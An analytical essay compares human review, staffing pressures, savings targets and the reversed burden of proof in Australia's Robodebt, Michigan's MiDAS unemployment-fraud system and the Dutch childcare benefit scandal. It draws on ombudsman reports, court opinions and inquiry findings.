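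One recipient, whom Glenn calls Mr R, phoned in early January 2017 because he thought DHS had counted a single employer as two. The employee saw the problem with the names but said that Mr R would have to verify the details online himself. If he went to an office, staff would direct him to a computer to use without help. DHS had no record of the call, though Glenn was satisfied that it took place. A week later Mr R spoke to someone who entered his figures for him, and he turned out to owe nothing.

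A formal request for reassessment didn't guarantee that anyone would look at the evidence either. Another recipient, Ms D, requested one online on 3 November 2016. She said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that DHS had reviewed and upheld the debt. She handed in her payslips six days after her request, and a specialist used them to reduce the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

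### Ms H's case

Glenn's most revealing case is that of a woman he calls Ms H, because an officer did examine her debt and still got it wrong.

In September 2016 DHS wrote to Ms H about her earnings from two employers between 2010 and 2012. She did not respond to the first letter, so the system applied the tax office data and charged her $5,874.53. The data recorded her as working for one employer, "business M", throughout the 2010-11 financial year. But she had left in November 2010, when she moved for personal reasons, and had told Centrelink this when she claimed benefit after the move.

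On 3 November 2016 Ms H asked for an online reassessment, said she had stopped working for business M, and uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. Centrelink also wanted payslips and a certificate from the employer confirming she had left. She tried to get them, but the business had changed hands several times.

A compliance officer completed the reassessment on 23 November and decided that she had worked for business M all year. The next day DHS sent her a letter saying that the review was complete and she did not need to do anything more. Eight days later a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full amount.

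Ms H phoned on 8 December, and staff sent her back to the website to provide bank statements she had already uploaded. On 13 December she told a compliance officer that the bank statements were the only documents she could get. By her account, the officer told her that without payslips and the certificate there was nothing she could do. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, the officer said that this was her responsibility and that she should complain to the tax office about the wrong dates.

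A document on Ms H's file recorded that Centrelink had already asked the employer, business M, about her on 6 December 2010, and that the business had confirmed she stopped working there on 26 November. After a manual reassessment on 18 January 2017, DHS reduced the debt to zero.

DHS accepted that its staff had made several mistakes, including the decision of 23 November. It also accepted that an officer should have stepped in earlier, since the online process was supposed to hand a case over to an officer when a recipient said she had left an employer. Glenn concluded that some staff did not fully understand the system.

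Poor training is enough to explain much of this, but the way DHS had set up the work made the mistakes easier to make. Under the old procedure, an officer would have asked the employer for payroll records or looked for earlier correspondence. The new procedure let the tax office dates stand unless the recipient disproved them, so an officer who was unsure could close the case by accepting those dates. The anonymous employee's claim that officers could not check earlier evidence would explain the oversight more directly, but nothing in Glenn's account shows that the officer in Ms H's case was following such an order.

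The officer who confirmed the dates in Ms H's case had the authority to change the result, and DHS already had the decisive document. A record of the case would show that a trained person had reviewed the debt and upheld it. The debt disappeared only after someone looked at the older file.

### More staff and the same averaging

DHS paused the OCI in January 2017 while it made improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report in April, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). *Operation Myrtleford* is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation into six people the royal commission had referred to it.

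The redesigned version gave people more help. DHS put the helpline number in its letters and sent the first ones by registered post. If a recipient had not completed the process after a second reminder, staff would try to phone. Recipients without payslips could enter the amounts shown on their bank statements, and the system would estimate their pay before tax. For people it classed as vulnerable, such as those who were homeless or needed an interpreter, DHS planned to have staff complete the review or guide them through it.

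The scheme also changed its name. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, lists the versions in its Robodebt Royal Commission guidance for staff. The versions after the pilot were, in order, the PAYG Manual Intervention Process (named after Australia's pay-as-you-go tax system), the OCI, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income.

The table sets the versions beside the procedure they replaced.

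| Version | Who worked out the debt | What happened without fortnightly figures from the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Older review, before Robodebt | An officer | The officer required records from the employer, and averaged only as a last resort |
| Pilot, 2015 | Staff, before or during a phone call | Staff averaged the tax office figure |
| Interim process, from July 2015 | An officer, by hand | The officer averaged the tax office figure |
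| OCI, from July 2016 | The system, unless a response triggered manual handling | The system averaged the tax office figure |
| Redesigned version, from February 2017 | The system in simple cases, staff in disputed or complex ones | DHS still averaged the tax office figure |

Staff became easier to reach in 2017, but DHS did not go back to routinely asking employers for missing pay records, the step that had made the older review reliable. Employees could explain the website, enter figures and assess documents that the recipient had found. The redesigned system gave recipients a provisional result, and DHS could apply the tax office data if they did not accept it within 14 days.

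Glenn's recommendations would have closed some of this gap. He wanted DHS to use its legal powers to get records from employers or banks when a recipient had asked for help and had made a genuine attempt to get them, or could not reasonably be expected to try. He also wanted staff to check DHS's own files when a recipient said a job had ended, which would have spared Ms H several months of trouble. He did not recommend ending averaging, but he asked DHS to explain it more clearly and to warn people that it might be less accurate if their income varied.

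DHS agreed to all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported significant progress in carrying them out. By then, recipients had a better chance of reaching someone who understood the process, but those who did not respond could still owe a debt based on averaged income.

Recipients also continued to report that staff could not explain the debts. A Senate committee, quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), heard from people who had asked Centrelink for an explanation and learned that their information was not on file, or received answers that contradicted earlier ones. Employees who can't find out how the agency calculated a debt are poorly placed to correct it, even if they have the formal authority to do so.

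### Michigan's "some level of staff involvement"

The UIA reported "some level of staff involvement" in about 28,000 MiDAS fraud cases but did not define the phrase. The mistakes it later found partly show what this involvement meant in practice, as the agency reversed nearly 5,000 of these findings because of quarterly averaging.

An employee could have exposed the problem by asking the employer for weekly pay records or the claimant's last day of work. In those cases, staff either did not get this information or did not act on it, so they did not effectively check the main fact on which the accusation depended.

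Quarterly averaging was the agency's own method, so even a conscientious employee who worked through the file and applied the method correctly might have reached the same false result as the computer. That employee would have lacked the instruction needed for meaningful review, much like the Australian officers who averaged incomes by hand.

An employee would have had to question a claimant and weigh the answer to judge whether the claimant had lied or had misunderstood a form. Employees may have done this in some of the 28,000 cases, but the agency's total does not show how many.

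On paper, the end of auto-adjudication in August 2015 allowed staff to reject any accusation and to contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

How much this change helped depended on when employees thought they needed more information. An employee who trusted a quarterly average would see a completed calculation and no reason to call anyone. The federal government's decision to disallow the method was therefore at least as important as the return of staff, because it removed a false reason for thinking the agency had already proved the case.

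### The unexplained Dutch scores

Dutch officials had more power over an individual case than most of the Australian staff. When the risk classification model selected an application for childcare benefit, an official had to review it by hand before Toeslagen decided. The official could check whether the childcare was registered, whether the parent's work justified the hours requested and whether the parent had paid the required share of the cost. If the file did not settle these questions, the official could phone the parent or ask for documents. The official could then approve, lower or stop the benefit.

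Amnesty International criticised Toeslagen for giving reviewers no information about what had produced an application's high score. The reviewers did not see the score itself either, so they had no particular fact to confirm or rule out. In Robodebt, an officer could at least see the two income figures that had caused the flag and look for an explanation of the difference.

Suppose the model selects a single parent mainly because she has requested many hours of childcare and has a low income. If the official knew this, an employment contract showing a full-time job might resolve the matter. Without the reason, the official has to go through the whole application, including the childcare contract and the proof of payment. The parent may fail to send one of these extra documents or may send it with a signature missing, and Toeslagen could lower or reclaim her benefit for either mistake, even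 if it had nothing to do with why she was selected.

Hiding the score may have reduced the pressure on officials to agree with it, but they could still infer from an application's selection that the model had scored it high. Hiding the score also kept them from noticing bad reasons for a high score. For example, officials could not see when an applicant's lack of Dutch nationality had raised the score, so they could neither object to the indicator nor tell the parent about it.

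Officials could override the model in any single case by approving the application, but they could not challenge the logic that repeatedly selected the same kinds of families for their review, or relax the "all or nothing" rule.

The officials who handled CAF cases knew why a family was under suspicion, and they had the authority to examine each parent's contract, payments and hours before acting. But when Toeslagen stopped a whole group's benefits first, a family had already lost the money it needed for childcare by the time an official opened its file.

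## Staff cuts, caseloads and savings targets

Governments set budgets before the cases existed, and those budgets largely determined how many files officials could open and how long they could spend on each. The evidence is strongest for Australia, where the government committed to a number of reviews and an amount of savings that DHS could not realistically deliver using the older procedure. The pressures in Michigan and the Netherlands were somewhat different, and their effect on review is harder to trace.

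### The caseload arithmetic

Glenn explains that before Robodebt, DHS checked only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies it found each year because manual checks cost too much. From 2010-11 DHS could store the matched data, so it still had records of the discrepancies it hadn't checked. In early 2015 it proposed reviewing all of them.

For 2016-17 it planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times the old annual number. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) reports that about 20,000 letters went out each week. At that rate, reaching the planned number would take about 39 weeks, most of the time between the full release in September 2016 and the end of the financial year in June.

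The table shows how many compliance officers DHS would have needed, depending on the hours spent per case, if each officer spent 1,500 hours a year on cases after leave, training and meetings. The hours per case are illustrative, since the actual time would have varied a great deal. One hour is enough to read a file and make a phone call. Five hours might also cover writing to an employer, chasing the reply and entering a year of fortnightly pay.

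| Cases a year | 1 hour each | 2.5 hours each | 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (investigated before Robodebt) | 13 officers | 33 officers | 67 officers |
| 300,000 (all discrepancies found in a year) | 200 officers | 500 officers | 1,000 officers |
| 783,000 (planned for 2016-17) | 522 officers | 1,305 officers | 2,610 officers |

At five hours a case, the old caseload needed a team small enough to fit on one floor of an office building, while the new one needed 2,610 people. The budget had already ruled out hiring that many staff or taking fewer cases, which left DHS with the option of spending less time on each case.

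### Savings that depended on less contact

The government expected the 2015 budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The proposal to cabinet estimated gross savings of $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about $1,270 per review. According to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, these savings depended on most cases running online from start to finish, with as little involvement from DHS staff as possible.

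Glenn lists where the efficiencies would come from: DHS would stop asking employers and other third parties for information, the system would send the letters, much of the calculation would move online, and recipients would enter their own figures. Recipients thus took on work that DHS employees used to do, and DHS saved money by no longer collecting the best evidence of what people had earned.

DHS also discouraged people from calling. The commission found that employees designing the system had used "behavioural insights", research on how people respond to choices and messages, and had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The omission was part of the savings plan, though many recipients thought it was an oversight.

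Officers' wages would have been a large expense, though probably not large enough on their own to make the scheme unviable. If an officer's time cost $60 an hour, five hours on each of the 866,857 reviews would have cost about $260 million. That is nearly a quarter of the $1.1 billion the scheme was expected to save, so the projected gross saving would still have been substantial.

Careful review also threatened the savings because officers with real pay records would have found fewer and smaller debts. In five of the complaints that Glenn investigated, debts totalling $16,211 fell to $1,210 after reassessment. People who complain to an ombudsman are more likely than others to have been wronged, so the reduction across the whole scheme would probably have been less than this 93 per cent. But if proper evidence had only halved the expected savings, the loss would have been $550 million, about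 twice the illustrative wage bill.

When Glenn's office asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, DHS replied that it had not. It therefore seems to have had no estimate of how much of its savings figure was money people didn't owe.

Bajkowski (2022), in *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live*, reports that cabinet papers released to the royal commission show that senior ministers questioned the scheme's key financial assumptions before it became policy. They were also concerned about whether DHS's repeated compliance drives gave value for money. The royal commission later recommended that the two departments document the assumptions behind such savings, with their sources, and give them to the finance department to test. If that rule had been in place, someone outside DHS could have asked why a discrepancy that officers had ranked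 too low to investigate was assumed to be worth about $1,270.

### "Deliver the numbers"

Once the savings were in the budget, DHS could not slow down without missing a target. Karen Harfield, who was DHS's general manager for customer compliance, described this pressure to the royal commission in December 2022. According to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022), she said she had realised by about September 2016 that the system was averaging the incomes of more people than DHS had intended. She suggested to her superior, deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, that the problems needed a "major response".

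Harfield said that Golightly reacted angrily and could not be moved from a direction of "deliver the numbers". Harfield told the commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions.

Harfield was describing her own division six years later, and Golightly had died and could not give her side. Harfield also acknowledged that she had concentrated less on fixing the averaging than on getting recipients to answer online. Still, her account fits DHS's incentives. Sending doubtful cases back to officers would have taken staff time and reduced the number of interventions DHS could complete. Encouraging more people to respond online might also have reduced averaging, without requiring DHS to change its target.

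A target for interventions also gave managers no reason to distinguish correct debts from false ones. A case counted as an intervention whether the system averaged a casual worker's wages and sent a bill or an officer spent a day checking payslips and found that the person owed nothing, but the officer's check used far more of the budget.

### Bringing people back

The plan assumed most recipients could use the website without help. Many couldn't, and answering their calls brought back much of the work DHS had hoped to eliminate.

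DHS had reason to expect this. In September 2015, a year before the full release, the Ombudsman's office had warned that moving services online often leads people to contact Centrelink more, because they need help getting access or want to know the status of their claim. DHS's risk plan for the project listed insufficient resources as a danger, but Glenn noted that its list of possible causes omitted extra demand from people who found the system hard to use. DHS had also put off testing the screens with users until 2017, according to the royal commission.

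DHS recruited new staff for the rollout and moved others from elsewhere in the department, but Glenn thought it had put too few of them on the phones. Training was also uneven. The specialist compliance teams had detailed training plans. Ordinary call-centre and counter staff had instructions to answer general enquiries, help people register for online accounts and refer them to the compliance line, but they had no material showing what recipients would see on screen.

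Glenn also describes the complaint of Mr J, who had a debt of $92.28. Mr J spent more than 47 minutes on his first call before an employee told him that the calculation seemed to be wrong and he needn't do anything. He called again for 20 minutes but couldn't get this confirmed. Two days later he received a letter demanding payment, and after 30 minutes on a third call an employee suggested that he visit a service centre for his login details. He went, but the website kept crashing. DHS cancelled the debt after he gave someone his earnings verbally.

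Mr J spent over an hour and a half on the phone about $92.28. He settled the matter by telling an employee what he had earned, which he could have done on the first call. DHS later admitted that its officers' inability to explain the debt indicated a "knowledge gap", but it refused him compensation.

Ms M's case shows the same waste over a longer period. She reported at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months over a debt of $533.33. An officer looked at documents she had handed in, then told her to go back online and finish the review herself. In February 2017 she was still waiting for an internal appeal. DHS had saved the time one officer would have needed to handle her case from start to finish, but then repeatedly spent time on it.

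DHS brought in short-term and labour-hire employees to deal with enquiries, which added to the scheme's costs. The commission found that it became clear the scheme would never reach its savings target, partly because of these added costs and partly because DHS had overestimated the number and size of the debts. Nobody knows how many of the debts DHS recovered would have been smaller than the cost of collecting them if DHS had calculated them from payslips.

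### Targets for contract staff

In August 2019, several former compliance officers whom labour-hire companies had employed and supplied to DHS said the department pressed them to close cases quickly. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* summarises the accounts of six of them. One said they had to complete three "finalisations" a day and 15 a week, and that team leaders read out individual totals at daily meetings. Another said the minimum was 15 debts raised a week. A photograph from a debt-raising office showed a whiteboard listing employees' names, how many cases each had closed and how long they had taken.

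An officer who handles three cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a half hours for each, including calls and notes. That might be ample for a person with steady wages and a full set of payslips, but it is tight for someone with several casual jobs, one of them at a business that has closed. Averaging was most likely to go wrong in that second kind of case. Even at three cases a day, DHS would have needed 1,305 officers to handle its planned caseload for 2016-17, as the table shows.

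The target's effect depended on whether it counted debts or finalisations. A quota of debts would have penalised an officer for finding that someone owed nothing. A quota of finalisations would not have done so directly, but it would have penalised an officer for waiting three weeks for a bank to send old statements, since accepting the tax office figure closed the case sooner.

The former officers also described pressure over how they handled calls. One said she had failed quality checks because she was too empathetic and her calls went on too long. When DHS colleagues had given a recipient wrong information, she was not supposed to apologise for it. The approved wording was "I'm sorry that's what you heard". Another said she had only 40 seconds to write her notes between calls. An officer who later opened the file would have had to rely on those notes.

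DHS denied setting such targets. Its spokesman, Hank Jongen, said staff did not have to finalise a prescribed number of reviews each week and the numbers on the whiteboard were not debt targets. He described BOOST, the management programme that the former officers blamed, as a way for teams to identify and deal with problems. But he also said finalising reviews was a key point of discussion for compliance teams, and labour-hire companies put employees who fell short of expectations on "performance recovery plans".

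Both sides could be partly right, since DHS may have had no formal quota while team leaders enforced an informal one. The difference would have mattered little to a contract worker who could easily lose the job. Crikey (2019) found an advertisement from the labour-hire firm Chandler Macleod for people who could assess health and welfare payments and "reach daily KPI's and targets". The firm would not confirm that DHS was the client, but another of its advertisements, with almost identical text, named DHS. The advertisement supports the claim that there were daily targets, but it does not establish what they counted.

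One of the six said that when figures didn't add up, she took them to her team leader. She said others under pressure would decide a case looked all right and send it off, but she did not blame them, because they needed the work. Hiring more people had given DHS more capacity to review cases, but people on short contracts with a daily count could not easily use it for difficult ones.

According to SBS's *Government ignores advice to improve Centrelink it reportedly paid $150,000 for*, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers recommended abandoning performance targets that Centrelink was clearly not going to meet, and DHS reportedly rejected the recommendation. The royal commission wrote that the government had hired the same firm to help with the scheme's clumsier parts but had never taken receipt of a critical report the firm prepared. It isn't clear that both accounts concern the same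 document.

### Michigan's layoffs and penalty fund

Michigan had far fewer cases. The UIA counted about 50,000 fraud cases in the 22 months or so between the launch of MiDAS and the end of auto-adjudication. Spending five hours on each case would have taken about 90 officers, each working 1,500 hours a year. Reviewing only the 20,000 or so cases that MiDAS decided alone would have taken fewer than 40. The agency had just bought a $47 million computer system and could have afforded that many officers, so caseload alone is a poor explanation for the absence of review.

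Press and academic accounts of MiDAS commonly report that the UIA laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced the system. A cut of that size would have made careful checks harder. But the agency also collected taxes from employers and paid ordinary claims, so the figure does not show how many fraud investigators lost their jobs.

If most of the layoffs came before MiDAS, the UIA may have automated work it no longer had the staff to do, whereas later layoffs would suggest that it may have bought the system partly to cut the payroll. The agency would probably have shrunk somewhat with any computer system, because unemployment in Michigan had been falling since the recession of 2008-09 and the federal government funds states' unemployment offices largely according to their workload.

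Penalty money has attracted more suspicion. Michigan could charge people it found guilty of fraud up to four times the benefit they had wrongly received. On a disputed $3,000, that meant a penalty of up to $12,000 on top of repayment. The penalties went into a special state fund, and according to press reports in 2016, its balance grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million over roughly five years.

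Growth on that scale gave the state a financial interest in fraud findings and no budgetary reason to look for mistakes in them. It does not prove that officials designed MiDAS to raise revenue, because tens of thousands of findings under a law with fourfold penalties would have filled the fund whatever the designers wanted. The state's technology department said that MiDAS should run without human intervention. That aim, to save labour, is better documented than any wish to profit from the accused, which has to be inferred from the fund's balance.

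### Dutch enforcement that had to pay for itself

The evidence that staff cuts reduced human review to a formality is weaker in the Netherlands than in Michigan, and much weaker than the evidence of budget pressure in Australia. Toeslagen matched the number of applications its risk classification model selected each month to the staff it had. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications over its lifetime, or about 1,160 a month. Fewer than 50 officers could have examined that many, spending five hours on each application.

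Toeslagen was short of staff by 2019, when the backlog of objections and complaints led it to stop using the model. It had presumably caused some of that backlog itself, since parents who lost a year's benefit over a missing signature had a strong reason to object.

The CAF investigations are harder to explain by a lack of staff. Toeslagen could stop the benefits of a whole group with one decision, while examining each family took hours, but the groups could be quite small. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 investigation. At five hours per family, reviewing their cases would have taken 1,160 hours, less than a year's work for one officer, and Toeslagen could have found that time before it stopped the payments.

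Financial expectations are a more promising explanation. Amnesty International's report on the Dutch model describes a "business case" under which tougher fraud enforcement had to recover at least as much money as it cost. Amnesty argued that this gave the tax authority a perverse incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

The "all or nothing" rule strengthened that incentive. If a parent received €10,000 in benefit for the year but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare costs, Toeslagen's reading of the law allowed it to reclaim all €10,000, enough to pay for many checks that found nothing. Correcting only the part of the benefit connected with the unpaid €300 would have recovered a few hundred euros at most, perhaps less than the cost of the check.

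The financial expectation meant that a more lenient reading of the law would have had a visible cost, and that an official who wanted to treat a small mistake as minor was arguing against the budget as well as the law. This does not show that Toeslagen adopted the rule for financial reasons, and the courts long accepted its reading of the law.

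## How the burden of proof moved to the accused

An authority that has no time to investigate a suspicion can ask the accused person to disprove it. That person then bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence that settles a disputed fact. In all three schemes, the authority could also decide against people by default if they did not answer, or did not answer in the required form. An officer who opened such a case would find the original suspicion and no valid reply, which left very little to weigh.

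The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that under Robodebt, DHS invited recipients "to provide evidence to rebut the inference" that they had under-reported their earnings.

### The Robodebt letter

Under the OCI, recipients got a letter in their account on myGov, the government's online portal, or at the last address Centrelink had for them. The letter listed the tax office's figures and gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. It warned that DHS would otherwise update their record with those figures.

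Glenn found that the early letters left out the helpline number and the fact that recipients could ask for more time or for an officer's help. They also did not make clear that accepting the tax office's figures could increase a debt. To see the information online, recipients without a myGov account first had to create one.

According to The Conversation's *Behavioural experts quietly shaped robodebt’s most devilish details*, DHS's behavioural advice on the letter covered even its colours. At a briefing on 6 January 2017, the Ombudsman's office recommended adding the helpline number to the letter. DHS put it in bold on the first page that month, then moved it to ordinary type on the back page in February.

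The Robodebt letter used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but it was not a formal legal notice. The older procedure did use legal notices. A current recipient who ignored one could lose their payments, and a former recipient could face up to 12 months in prison. But if the recipient did not send payslips, the officer wrote to the employer. Robodebt removed the legal threat, and a person who did not reply became far more likely to be given a false debt.

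Many people had good reasons for not answering. DHS was asking about earnings from as far back as 2010-11, and many of the people it contacted had stopped receiving benefits long ago. Ms G, one of the complainants in Glenn's report, had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She wrote that she saw the debt notice a few days before giving birth, and that her baby was then ill in hospital. When she emailed to ask for an explanation, an employee tried to phone her once. DHS automatically referred the debt to a collection agency on 2 December 2016. DHS later used her payslips to reduce the debt from $2,914.20 to $610.07.

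Ms B had received benefits for only six weeks. While she was overseas, DHS sent her letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. An officer eventually reduced her debt from $1,441.64 to $267.51. Both women did owe something, but DHS could not infer how much from their silence.

### Answers that created debts

Replying did not always help. Mr S worked as a casual security guard in 2011-12, and his pay changed every fortnight with his shifts. He told Glenn's office that he had claimed benefits only for periods when he had no work. On 22 October 2016 he went online and confirmed the tax office's figure, because it was the correct total for the year. The next day he received a letter saying he owed $3,777.43.

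Mr S said Centrelink then told him to provide payslips, which he did not have, and said it would not accept bank statements. His employer had gone out of business. DHS had no direct record of asking him for payslips, but its files showed he had reported having no evidence because two of the businesses had closed. On 4 January 2017, after he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his income, his debt fell to zero.

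DHS told Glenn that it would have used a fortnightly breakdown if Mr S had provided one. But DHS had asked him in the letter to confirm his income, and the online system did not clearly state that DHS would average it. Mr S answered the question accurately and got the same result as someone who had not replied. An officer who later opened the file may even have read his answer as an admission.

The system also averaged earnings when answers were incomplete. If a recipient entered earnings for only some fortnights, it spread the rest of the annual total over the others. The person in the earlier example earned $1,300 in each of 12 fortnights and nothing in the other 14. If she enters earnings from eight payslips and leaves the other 18 fortnights blank, the system spreads the remaining $5,200 over those 18. At the same simplified benefit rates, she receives a false debt of about $1,320, even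 though she has proved two-thirds of her earnings.

Another complainant, Ms C, had studied and worked for several employers in 2013. She agreed with the annual totals but did not know how to correct the fortnightly amounts, and the system produced a debt of $4,386.09. She struggled to find payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. After a collection agency demanded immediate payment, she agreed to pay $500 and then $80 a week. She wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. An officer later recalculated the debt as $507.55.

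### Payslips from six years earlier

Recipients could have avoided these debts with complete pay records, but when the scheme began, the DHS website said that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years. DHS later changed its website to say that people should keep their records indefinitely, but this did not help those who had already thrown them away.

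Asking a former employer for records could be difficult too. Glenn lists employers who had changed payroll systems or paid in cash, and some who were former partners with a history of violence. The royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times adds that some people were embarrassed to reveal they had received benefits. DHS had the power to get the records itself but no longer used it.

Recipients could use bank statements instead of payslips, although these show pay after tax and banks can charge for old ones. Glenn found that DHS had always accepted bank statements when other evidence was unavailable, but several complainants said staff had told them it accepted only payslips. A recipient who believed this could reasonably give up.

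In the 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact, and half of those accepted the tax office figure. These results had already suggested that about 80 per cent of people would not supply better income information. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the OCI.

The two percentages measure slightly different things, since some pilot cases produced no debt, but they are close enough to suggest that averaging on this scale was a predictable result of the design. Having an officer approve each of the 99,404 debts would have made little difference if the officer had only the annual total.

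### Michigan's questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) used a missed deadline as proof of fraud. When MiDAS received conflicting information about an important fact, it could stop the claimant's payments and create a case that established an overpayment and any fraud penalties, according to the UIA (2023). The system also sent a questionnaire.

Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued over what happened next. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* sets out the procedure. MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the UIA had written and a software company had coded:

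1. MiDAS detected a discrepancy and issued the questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online, or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the logic tree required a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency or concealed information.
4. If the claimant answered in time but chose certain multiple-choice options, the result was also fraud, even if they had indicated that they did not intentionally give false information.
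5. MiDAS sent out the findings and a list of overpayments. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, and it could later take tax refunds. After that, the UIA could take part of the person's wages.

According to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, one question asked claimants to answer yes or no to whether they had intentionally provided false information to get benefits they were not entitled to, and the notice did not say why the UIA suspected them. Someone who had made a mistake could deny intent, but could not explain a discrepancy that the agency had not described. MiDAS had no programming to assess a claimant's intent. A later appeals court summary on FindLaw describes the same two routes to a fraud finding, through an unreturned form or certain answers.

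An older, more informative questionnaire had included facts about the allegation and warned that failing to respond would result in a fraud finding. The consulting company CSG Government Solutions advised the UIA to reduce the number of answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the answer that a mistake had caused the overpayment. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive.

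But CSG also recommended a clearer title, an explanation of the evidence and the amounts at stake. The UIA's new form had none of these and dropped the old warning about not responding. The new multiple-choice answers were easier for a computer to process, but they gave claimants less chance to understand the accusation.

The UIA also sent questionnaires about old claims to people who no longer received benefits. According to another opinion in the case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the questionnaires went to the online accounts of claimants from the six preceding years. People who had found work had little reason to keep checking those accounts, so they could miss the accusation.

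Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. Her former employer had told the UIA that she quit, which could make her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner reviewed her file and opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account. Cahoo had chosen electronic notices, but admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's emails and did not read its letters, since she was no longer seeking benefits. Because she did not reply to the questionnaire, the UIA found in May 2015 that she had committed fraud.

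A UIA witness who reviewed the file concluded that examiners had both opened the case and helped make the finding. But the court noted that staff applied the same logic trees as the computer. An examiner who followed them had to find fraud when there was no reply, whatever the reason, so the examiner's review would have been nominal.

CSG had suggested that MiDAS recommend decisions for examiners to review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This would have restored some human judgment, although agreeing with MiDAS would still have been easier than overruling it.

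Kristen Mendyk's case is more ambiguous. The UIA sent its questionnaires and fraud findings to an address where she no longer lived. MiDAS recorded status changes in her cases within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., though a UIA witness attributed the decisions to an examiner. By February 2014 the agency was demanding $32,748, including $22,702 in penalties, and it later took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

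Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. In 2017 she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. Her admission does not prove what she intended, because people settle for many reasons, including the risk of owing much more. The UIA had judged her intent years earlier without hearing from her.

Martin, who had split her fortnightly pay in half to report it weekly, fought the accusation. Northern Express reports that it took her a year and a half to win and that she did not learn the details of the case against her until the end. If the UIA had told her at the start which figures did not match, she could have explained the difference in a few sentences.

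People inside and outside the agency objected to these rules. Stephen Geskey, an attorney who led the UIA's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". His testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

In September 2015 a federal Department of Labor official told the UIA's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the agency had to investigate completely and give the accused a chance to rebut the allegations before finding fraud. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" reading the rules and had found no substantive limit on automated decisions. The agency had stopped auto-adjudicating fraud the month before, but she still defended the practice as legal.

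### The fourfold penalty

The fourfold penalty made a default finding very expensive. It applied to improper benefits of $500 or more, while smaller sums carried a twofold penalty. Claimants also had to repay the benefits, so someone found to have improperly received $2,400 owed that amount plus a $9,600 penalty, for a total of $12,000 before interest.

| Benefits to repay | Penalty | Total before interest |
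|---|---|---|
| $499 | $998 | $1,497 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $2,400 | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| $6,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| $7,095 | $28,380 | $35,475 |

One extra dollar of benefits could increase the total by about $1,000. The $6,000 example comes from the American Bankruptcy Institute, which adds that the UIA would almost always argue that bankruptcy could not cancel the debt. The last row is for Cahoo, whose total the court gives as $34,475, although the two amounts it lists add up to $1,000 more.

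A penalty this severe might be defensible for proven fraud, but a person who made an honest mistake should have owed at most the benefits they had wrongly received. In the $2,400 example, $9,600 of the $12,000 depended on whether the person had acted intentionally, and an unanswered form was enough to decide that.

### Proving every childcare cost

The law already required Dutch parents to prove their claims. Toeslagen could reasonably ask for a contract, invoices and bank statements, which parents would normally have. The burden became oppressive because Toeslagen sometimes stopped payments first and could treat one gap in the evidence as a complete failure to prove the claim.

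When Toeslagen stopped a whole group's benefits in a CAF investigation, each family had to gather its evidence while paying the full cost of childcare. Parents who could not pay might have to take their child out of care and work less. Their right to the benefit depended partly on their working hours, so losing the payment could also undermine their future claims.

The House of Representatives committee and the National Ombudsman both criticised Toeslagen for failing to tell parents clearly what was wrong with their evidence. A parent might send many documents and be told only that they were insufficient. She could then send the same documents again or guess which one was missing. Staff also sometimes failed to record documents, so a complete reply could look as if it had never arrived.

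Take the earlier example of the "all or nothing" rule, a parent with €10,000 in benefit and a €300 shortfall. Suppose a year of her childcare costs €12,000, so that her own share is €2,000, and she can prove that she paid only €1,700. A proportionate calculation would look like this:

- Proven costs: €10,000 + €1,700 = €11,700
- State's share of the costs: €10,000 ÷ €12,000 = 83.3 per cent
- Benefit due on the proven costs: 83.3 per cent of €11,700 = €9,750
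- Amount to repay: €10,000 − €9,750 = €250

Toeslagen reclaimed the full €10,000, which is 40 times as much. The official deciding her case was in a similar position to the Michigan examiner with an unanswered questionnaire, but had plenty of evidence and was not allowed to give it any weight.

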